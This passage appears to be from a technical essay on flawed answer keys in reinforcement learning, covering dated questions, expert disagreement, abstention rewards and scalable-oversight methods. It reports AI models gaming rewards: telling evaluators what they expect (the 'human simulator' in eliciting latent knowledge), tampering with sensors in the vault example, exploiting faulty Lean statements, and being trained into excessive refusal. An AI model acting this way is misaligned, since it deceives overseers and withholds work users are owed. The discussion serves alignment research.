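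The rule also has to specify which dates count. If any correctly dated answer earned credit, the model could always choose a safe one, such as "the conjecture was open in 1990". The verifier should therefore require an answer for either the date in the question or the latest date the model has evidence for.

*Supersede* (2026) uses a related reward for agents that track changing information. An answer gets credit for containing the current value and a penalty for containing a value known to be out of date. Because the program looks for these values anywhere in the answer, a model that correctly explains what changed, giving both the old and new values, could get both the credit and the penalty.

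### Why dated questions can still favour old facts

Adding a date to a question makes the reward correct, but it doesn't determine what the model learns. Suppose a trainer adds "as of 2021" to every question in an old dataset and uses it to train a model with knowledge up to 2026. Whenever a fact has changed since 2021, the rewarded answer is the older one. The model can earn full reward by reading the date and recalling what was true then, or by always preferring the older of two answers it knows. Both habits produce the same answers on this dataset, so they earn the same reward.

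When users leave out the date, a model that learned to read dates will probably give the current fact, while one that learned to prefer older facts will give the answer from 2021. This risk follows from how training works but has not been measured here. It may be small for a strong model that already handles dates well, but such a model would also learn little about dates from the training.

The trainer can separate the two habits by asking the same question with different dates and with no date. For the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, the key would be "open" as of June 2026, "disproved" as of August 2026, and "disproved" when the question has no date. A model that always prefers the older answer would fail two of the three. Dating questions reduces the work of keeping keys current, but the undated ones still need regular checking.

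## Questions on which experts disagree

Adding a date to a question doesn't help if experts disagree about the answer today. How to handle such a question depends on why they disagree. The question may leave out a detail that affects the answer, the experts may follow different conventions or guidelines, or they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

### Three reasons for a dispute

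Graded exercise therapy, the disputed treatment for ME/CFS, illustrates all three. "Should this patient try graded exercise therapy?" has no single answer if it leaves out the diagnosis. One physician may picture a patient with back pain and another a patient with ME/CFS. They may agree about the medicine, so the trainer should add the diagnosis to the question, or drop the question if nobody can tell what its author meant.

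The answer to "Do guidelines recommend the therapy for ME/CFS?" depends on the guideline. The trainer can name one in the question, since a question about NICE's advice has one answer whatever other institutes conclude. Alternatively, the trainer can accept several answers, as long as each includes the guideline or convention it is based on. In the physics question that didn't specify Pauli matrices or spin operators, for example, the trainer could reward either energy if the answer includes the matching convention. Without that condition, a model that confuses the two conventions could still match one of the accepted numbers.

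Experts can disagree about whether a therapy helps people with ME/CFS even when they have the same patients and trials in mind. A trainer who accepted both "yes" and "no" would reward every answer. The trainer can instead ask the model what the main positions are, how many experts hold each one and what evidence they cite, and reward an accurate report. Someone can check the accuracy of that report even while the medical question stays open.

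Trainers can find out which kind of dispute they have by asking the experts to explain their answers to each other. If the experts agree once a missing fact is supplied, the question was incomplete. If each accepts the other's answer under the other's convention, the key should include both answers. Some disputes will disappear because one expert made a mistake. *HLE-Verified*'s 689 uncertain items probably include several of these cases. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids deciding in advance whether differences between people's labels are information or noise.

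### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark for conversations about health. Physicians judged whether a model's response met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so if a trainer used one physician's verdict as the answer key, a second physician would contradict it more than a fifth of the time.

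In a separate process, a group had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% of those where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of those where neither applied. This suggests first trying to clarify the question or add missing context. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would leave most of the disagreement in place.

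Differences in strictness between physicians also explain little of the variation in their verdicts, about 2%. Some of the remaining variation may be chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypical cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians may disagree on open medical questions despite the low figure for uncertain medicine, because they were judging responses. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should explain the uncertainty. If this explains the low figure, it supports rewarding accurate reports of a dispute, since experts may agree on what a good report contains.

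Agreement also varies by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored the same answers agreed 95% of the time on a set of cases about managing patients, but only 67% of the time on a set of diagnostic cases. On the diagnostic set, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians' scores 68% of the time, compared with 28% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. The rewards a trainer gets from the same expert opinions could therefore vary greatly depending on which model is the verifier.

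### Wrong labels and disputed labels

Wrong labels are hard to tell from disputed ones in preference data, where the answer key is people's choice of the better of two responses. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. They measured how much seeing a similar labelled pair changed the probability a model gave to each label, and flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that conflicted with it most, telling it to report only objectively wrong labels and ignore toss-ups.

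Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The response labelled as better suggests trying to drive as a test, while the other recommends taking a bus or an Uber.

Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. At least 19 of the 118 were not among the 191 errors Gemini had confirmed, so a second model confirmed no more than about half of those 191.

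Gemini found an error in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two of these models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, not much better than the 54% to 57% expected if each had picked pairs at random at its own rate.

Calling all 191 labels wrong is therefore too strong. The 38 unanimous cases are the safest to correct, although the three models could share a bias. Song and colleagues think the models differ mainly in how bad a choice has to be before they call it an error. Gemini also changed its verdict on 9 of 99 training pairs when asked again.

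Their training experiment doesn't settle the matter. A model trained on the full HH-RLHF training set favoured the labelled response in 71% of a clean sample of pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong. Those labels evidently conflict with the rest of the data, but a minority's sincere preferences would too. When the models disagree about a label, a trainer would do better to ask several people and keep all their votes than to reverse the label.

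### What a single key does to a split question

Suppose 60% of experts answer A and 40% answer B. If the trainer stores the majority answer as the key, A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. If the key comes from one expert chosen at random, a model that gives answer A in a share $x$ of its rollouts has an expected reward of

$$0.6x+0.4(1-x)=0.4+0.2x$$

The average reward is highest when $x$, the probability that the model answers A, is 1. A model that copies the experts' split receives 0.52 on average, while one that always answers A receives 0.60. The verifier also ignores how confident the model sounds. "Certainly A" receives the same reward as "A, although many experts prefer B", so the model has no incentive to mention the disagreement.

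Partial credit doesn't solve this. Suppose answer A gets a reward of 0.6 and answer B gets 0.4, and a group of 16 rollouts contains eight of each. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. They would get the same advantages if A's reward were 1 and B's were 0.

### Rewarding an accurate report of the split

The trainer can instead have the model state a probability $q$ that an expert will choose A, and compare it with the experts' votes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the expert chooses A and 0 if the expert chooses B. Lower scores are better. When 60% of experts choose A, the expected score is

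$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2=0.24+(q-0.6)^2$$

The best report is therefore 60/40, with an expected score of $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24$. Reporting A with full confidence has an expected score of $0.6\times0+0.4\times1=0.40$. No report can have an expected score below 0.24, because that much comes from the disagreement.

This works only if the trainer keeps the votes. If the trainer scores every report against the majority answer, the outcome is always 1, the Brier score is $(1-q)^2$, and the best report is again full confidence in A.

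Researchers kept people's votes well before RLVR. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) contrasts resolving disagreement, by combining the votes into a single label or filtering out disputed items, with learning from it. One example of the latter is training on soft labels, which give each answer its share of the votes. For this method, Plank cites a 2019 paper by Peterson and colleagues and a broader survey by Uma and colleagues. With a soft label of 60/40, the usual loss in supervised training is $-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is also lowest when $q$ is 0.6.

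*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing the votes to one label forces a model to express false confidence on ambiguous items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), small image classifiers trained on soft labels became less certain about images that people found ambiguous. This is some evidence that the method works, but classifying images is much simpler than answering expert questions in free text.

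*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) brings the Brier score into RLVR. The model gives an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is correct, and receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Suppose again that the key comes from a random expert. Answering A with 60% confidence earns $0.6-0.24=0.36$ on average, while answering A with full confidence earns 0.20. Answering B with an honest 40% earns 0.16. The model does best if it gives the more popular answer and reports how likely it is to match.

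A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but with it, answering A with 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving up on the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

This reward still uses one key per question. A model can learn to report 60% if it sees many similar disputes whose keys come from different experts. But if it repeatedly sees the same question with the same key, it can learn to give that answer with full confidence.

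If experts split 60/40 in favor of answer A, that doesn't mean A has a 60% chance of being true. The minority may have better evidence, or both sides may rely on the same flawed trial. The question should therefore be explicitly about the distribution of expert opinion, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the split as its own estimate of whether A is true.

### Credit for "I don't know"

A simpler proposal is to give credit for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including HLE, gave no credit for declining.

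"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

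In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on SimpleQA with four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer twice and decline if its answers were inconsistent. This method lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer would have had reason to reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised the score at every penalty they tried. Without it, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

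Giving credit for declining to answer doesn't fully solve the problem of questions that split experts. In the 60/40 example, a model would answer A if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 point and decline if it were 3. Either way, the user doesn't learn that experts disagree. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, and that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous questions.

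Several teams have trained models with such rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, Llama 3.1-8B with retrieved documents gave wrong answers to 43.5% of questions on CRAG, a factual benchmark. Training with this reward reduced that to 19.4%, and the model answered 56.6% of questions correctly. Training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward produced slightly more right answers (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%).

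The same reward can make a model far too cautious. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, and the model learned to decline 83% of the questions. Its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In Wei and colleagues' own test of this model on Natural Questions without retrieved documents, the share fell only from 27.7% to 23.5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the training setup.

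Gao and colleagues attribute the excessive caution to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. In such a group, GRPO reinforces a lone refusal as strongly as it would reinforce a lone answer that matched the key. Early in training, these groups are common enough to teach the model to decline before it has learned to answer. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues give credit for declining only if no rollout in the group matches the key, and they initially train on half of the questions with an ordinary reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.3% of the questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 23.0% and 44.5% before.

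Wrong keys are particularly dangerous when the reward ranks a refusal above a wrong answer. In the example where the true answer is 12 and the key is 14, suppose 15 rollouts answer 12 and one declines. Under an ordinary reward, the key is inactive and has no effect, because no rollout matches it. Under Wei and colleagues' reward, the 15 correct answers earn −1 and the refusal earns 0, so the model learns to say that it doesn't know something it does know. Gao and colleagues' remedy doesn't prevent this, because it treats the lack of a match as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

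The amount of credit for declining to answer also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit could reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a different reward to teach Qwen3-8B to decline 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. The model's accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original level.

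### The case for a single key

A single answer key needs only one expert and lets teams compare their scores directly. Measuring how experts split on a question takes many more people. If six of ten experts choose A, the share of all experts who would choose A could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Two graders, as in most HealthBench cases, can show that a dispute exists but give almost no information about its size.

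Hedging on settled questions is also a problem. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should not say that experts are divided. Training only on disputed questions could teach a model to give that reply to every question, so the training set also needs questions on which experts agree.

Suppose experts agree on 950 of 1,000 questions and split 60/40 on the other 50. A model that reports every split accurately has an average Brier score of 0.012. One that always gives the majority answer with full confidence scores 0.020, only slightly worse. One that reports a 60/40 split on every question scores 0.164. When disputes are this rare, using a single answer key for every question does less harm than hedging on every question, but most of that harm falls on the questions where users most need to know about the dispute.

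Trainers can keep a single reference answer for most questions and pay for several experts only where a dispute seems likely. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a similar approach. Physicians gave many ratings to a core set of answers and fewer, targeted ratings to others, which settled most of the labels and kept a record of the disagreements. To keep results comparable, a team can report scores on agreed and disputed questions separately, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does.

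## Training a model whose knowledge exceeds every available reference

The remedies described so far rely on an expert, a source or a calculation that can show whether a key is right. All of these may be unavailable when a model knows more about a subject than the people who write and check its keys. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways to supervise models on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge without help.

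### Two ways to match a key

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must have worked this out to predict the footage, but the footage looks fine. The problem is how to train the system to report what it has worked out, which the paper calls its latent knowledge.

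The obvious method is to ask the system about simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and train it to agree with them. Two different strategies would then get a perfect score. A "direct translator" puts the system's understanding into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads the person.

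Answer keys create the same ambiguity. Suppose a model knows the true answers to 1,000 questions, but 50 of the keys are wrong. Thirty of the wrong keys contain predictable mistakes, such as popular misconceptions, and the other 20 contain typing errors that nobody could predict. The table shows how many keys each strategy matches.

| Questions | Number | Telling the truth | Predicting the author |
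|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Predictable mistake | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Typing error | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 980 |

Both strategies give the same answers on the 950 questions with correct keys, so the rewards there favour neither. The strategies differ only on the 30 predictable mistakes, where the model is rewarded for predicting the author. Adding another 10,000 correct keys of the same kind would not change this. Outdated and disputed keys can also reward predicting the author, because a model can match them by working out when the author wrote the question or which school of thought the author belonged to.

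In practice, a model may not learn an author's habits from so few examples. Christiano and colleagues reason that if a model could learn to be honest from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be tolerable. None of the audits found a rate near that low. Higher rates might still be safe, because a model also needs examples to learn to predict an author's mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and they assume that training produces an agent that earns the highest possible reward under any change of conditions. According to the first theorem, every such agent copies the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. This follows almost directly from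 the assumption, because an honest agent would lose reward on each of those mistakes. The theorem therefore describes the highest-scoring model, which a real training run may not produce.

The second theorem covers training in which every label is right. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of code samples as working or faulty, but would miss subtle bugs in other code. A training method that doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others may then produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict, including on the code where the engineer would be wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also applies only to training that judges the agent by its behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings.

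A preference for honesty is hard to build into training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward answers that vary with the model's internal state, because a human simulator, which answers as a person would, might largely ignore that state. The center's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find plausible. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward but are no more honest.

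### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues proposed a way to use current models to study the problem. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, including its mistakes, and measured how far the strong model surpassed the weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who know less than the model they supervise, but here the researchers have the true answers, so they can score the result.

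*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. A small model trained on true answers becomes the teacher. A large model trained on the teacher's labels becomes the student. A second copy of the large model, trained on true answers, shows the best result the student could hope for. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

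where each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 67.5% has recovered a quarter of the gap, and a student at 84% has recovered 80%.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap on the median language task. An extra term in the loss raised this to nearly 80%. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss as

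$$L=(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,y_w)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $y_w$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat f$ is the answer to which the student currently gives the highest probability. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the target a high probability. The weight $\gamma$ starts at 0 and grows during training, so the student learns first from the teacher's labels and then increasingly from its own answers.

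On a yes-or-no question, suppose the teacher's label is "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability $p$ above one half. The loss is then $-(1-\gamma)\ln(1-p)-\gamma\ln p$, which is lowest when $p=\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, the student's probability for "yes" settles at 75%, so its answer stays "yes". With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the probability moves towards 20%, and once it drops below one half, the student's preferred answer is also "no". For a question in isolation, the term preserves the student's disagreement with the label only if $\gamma$ is above one half.

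This may partly explain a weaker result in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), where the extra term helped slightly, but a version with the two arguments of the cross-entropy swapped did consistently better. The experiments used GPT-2 models, which are small and old, and gave the extra term a weight of only 0.2.

The main weakness of the confidence term is that it reinforces the student's confident answers whether or not they are right. A student that is confident in a misconception will keep it even when the teacher is correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports that the term helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were of similar strength. The experiments may also be easier than the real problem, because a large model is trained on so much human writing that it can probably predict human mistakes better than it can predict those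 of a small model.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use differences between supervisors. In training, the model learns to answer under oversight of varying quality, and its input includes the quality of that oversight. In deployment, it receives the input for an ideal evaluator. A trainer with answer keys from students, lecturers and expert panels could apply the same idea. The difficulty is that no ideal evaluator supplied any labels, so a model that takes "ideal" to mean "true" would have earned the same rewards as one that takes it to mean "what the best panel would say".

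### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without outside labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable and that do not contradict one another. It gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i))-I(D)$$

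where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label, "true" or "false". $P$ is the probability that the model gives this label after seeing all the other claims with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both carry the label "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without $I(D)$, labelling every claim "true" could score very well.

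Finding the best set outright would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

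The search can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can undo early mistakes. The model then trains on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues found that ICM matched training on true labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and recognising common misconceptions. They also tested it on a task at which models are much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on true labels.

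Their largest test used 5,000 pairs of responses. ICM labelled the better response in each pair, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one that relied on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. But another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so they measure how far the assistant agreed with that model's preferences and are weaker evidence of whether its answers were true.

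Labels can be coherent without being true, and a human simulator's answers can be perfectly coherent. In one test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the model connects quality with the sun. A false labelling that is more coherent than the true one would do more harm. Suppose the model can predict each of 100 labels with 80% probability when they follow the truth, and with 90% probability when they follow a popular belief. The log probabilities sum to −22.3 for the truth and −10.5 for the popular belief, so the search selects the popular belief.

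Later work cast doubt on how much ICM adds. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between showing no examples and showing many correct ones. A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83% to 100%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of task it is doing.

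When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on true labels gained roughly another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near-chance accuracy. A large set of correct labels evidently teaches a model things it did not already know. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on a preference dataset rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A researcher who knows the true labels could stop at the peak, but a trainer who needs the method doesn't have them. The misconceptions test also leaked information because its consistency rule grouped answers by their true labels, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others in its group.

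Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that are related to ICM but use less compute, under conditions closer to real use. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

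The most encouraging result came from a method that uses a few reliable answer keys. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Canavan and colleagues trained one on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a random safe command sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. The same probe reached only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, and political leaning also influenced its results on the political statements. Easy questions with certain answers are worth collecting, but success on them doesn't guarantee that a model will be truthful on hard ones.

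### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge only has to follow the dispute, not solve the problem. In the four-star question, for example, a judge who couldn't do the relativity could still understand the objection that the ratio cannot be negative. In training, the judge's verdict replaces the answer key, and the winning model gets the reward.

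In the best-known experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without a debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could support their claims by quoting the story. A judge who lacks the expertise to follow an argument has no similar quotations to rely on, so the gains may be smaller when the debaters have more skill than the judge, rather than access to a text the judge can't see.

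*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It treats debate, ICM and similar methods as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly probable under the pretrained model. According to its analysis, such methods succeed if the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the data. If two copies of a model share a misconception, nothing prompts either to challenge it, however long they debate.

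The judge can also introduce error, because the reward goes to the debater that convinces the judge. If the judge believes a misconception, arguing for it may be the easiest way to win. A debater that learned to do this would, like the human simulator, give the answer a person already believes, but with better arguments for it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. Suppose models A and B separately answer many yes-or-no questions. For each question, A could receive

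$$R=\ln\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two models' answers. $P(b)$ is how often B gives its answer overall, and $P(b\mid a)$ is how often B gives it when A answers $a$. If B answers "yes" half the time overall, but 80% of the time when A does, a match on "yes" earns A $\ln 1.6$, or 0.47. A mismatch costs 0.92, and the average is 0.19. If A answers "yes" to everything, its answers carry no information about B's and its reward is always zero. Majority voting has no such safeguard, because models that all say "yes" agree with the majority every time.

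The formula does not measure whether an answer is right. If A reversed all its answers, they would predict B's just as well and earn the same reward, so the trainer needs at least a few trusted answers to establish which direction is correct. A shared misconception also helps A predict B as much as shared knowledge does. This is a serious limitation because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated.

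An older scheme, Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004, can favour an informed minority. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents name Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% name Canberra, but the average prediction was 75% for Sydney and 25% for Canberra. Canberra scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47, and Sydney scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. The people who know the capital also know that many others get it wrong, which lowers the average prediction for Canberra.

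This works because different people know different things. Sixteen rollouts from a single model draw on the same knowledge, so they rarely contain an informed minority. A trainer would need models with different sources of knowledge, and at least some of those models would have to be right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model can be rewarded without a stored answer or a judge. If it writes its proof in Lean, a program can verify every step, even if no person has ever solved the problem.

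Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark built this way. Its 68 conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and all of the conjectures were open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five.

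Two of the five contradicted what mathematicians had expected, so training would have penalised these correct results if a dataset had used those expectations as keys. The first concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. In the second, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that a certain type of infinite network exists however strict one of its conditions becomes. The model proved that no such network exists once the condition is strict enough.

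*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes safeguards against cheating. The model and the checker run in separate isolated environments. The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stored statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and passes a fresh check by Lean's core program. A model therefore can't pass by changing a definition or assuming what it has to prove.

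The checker still depends on a correct translation of the problem into Lean. Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who curates a website of Erdős's problems, checked that they matched the originals. Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

Errors in such statements are common and can be hard to see. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five sets of Lean problems, describes several types:

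- Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so $3-5$ equals 0. A statement that uses natural numbers where the author meant integers can look right and mean something else.
- A mistranslation can produce assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the statement becomes provable without any of the intended mathematics.
- A statement can omit part of the task. One kept an inequality but left out the requirement to determine when the two sides are equal.

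Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks, apparently the same one, that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them proven mechanically. They also describe a system that translates ordinary mathematical answers into Lean before proving them. Its approvals were right 84.5% of the time, far less often than the proof check itself, which is almost always right.

Sometimes the original English statement is at fault. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the library behind the 50 statements, distinguishes mistranslations from source texts that omit details or misstate what their author meant. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 led mathematicians to refine the problem itself. The word "density" in problem 741 has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and that a third version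 remains open. A checker can correctly accept both results, but only a mathematician can decide which one answers Erdős's question.

Faulty statements can have a disproportionate effect on training because they are often the easiest to prove. If 20 of 1,000 statements contain contradictory assumptions that a model can exploit, and the model can prove 1% of the other 980, it will earn about 30 rewards, two-thirds of them for faulty statements. Repeated training could teach it to look for contradictions first. A mathematician should therefore read any suspiciously short proof before it earns a reward. *Formal Conjectures* similarly runs provers on the library periodically and revises a statement when the result exposes a fault.

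Proof checking also gives no reward to a model that finds the right argument but cannot formalise it. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in the plane, the proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

Some problems avoid this by asking for an object that a program can test directly, such as a graph with certain properties. But most research questions do not have this form, and the test can also be faulty. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another Epoch AI benchmark that dropped two problems in July 2026 because their test programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

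### Experiments and forecasts

Outside mathematics, trainers can check a model's answers against measurements and events. A model can predict which of two alloys will be stronger, and a laboratory can then test both. It can also forecast an election or a company's sales, and the trainer can score its stated probability once the result is in. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand, so such rewards can teach a model things that no expert knows.

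The main drawback of using forecasts is delay, since a forecast that takes a year to resolve can't be scored during a training run that lasts a few weeks. Trainers can instead use past events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model has a search tool, they must restrict it to documents from before the event, because a single later article can reveal the outcome.

Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one model always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first model's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, so on average the first model is ahead by 0.01. It would take about 340 independent events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Scoring forecasts therefore works better for large collections of similar questions than for a few important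 ones.

A measurement can also differ from the fact it stands for. In the vault example, a system that predicts the camera footage perfectly earns full reward even if the diamond is gone. Similarly, a model rewarded for predicting a blood marker learns about the marker, which may or may not indicate whether patients will live longer.

### Who may overrule the key

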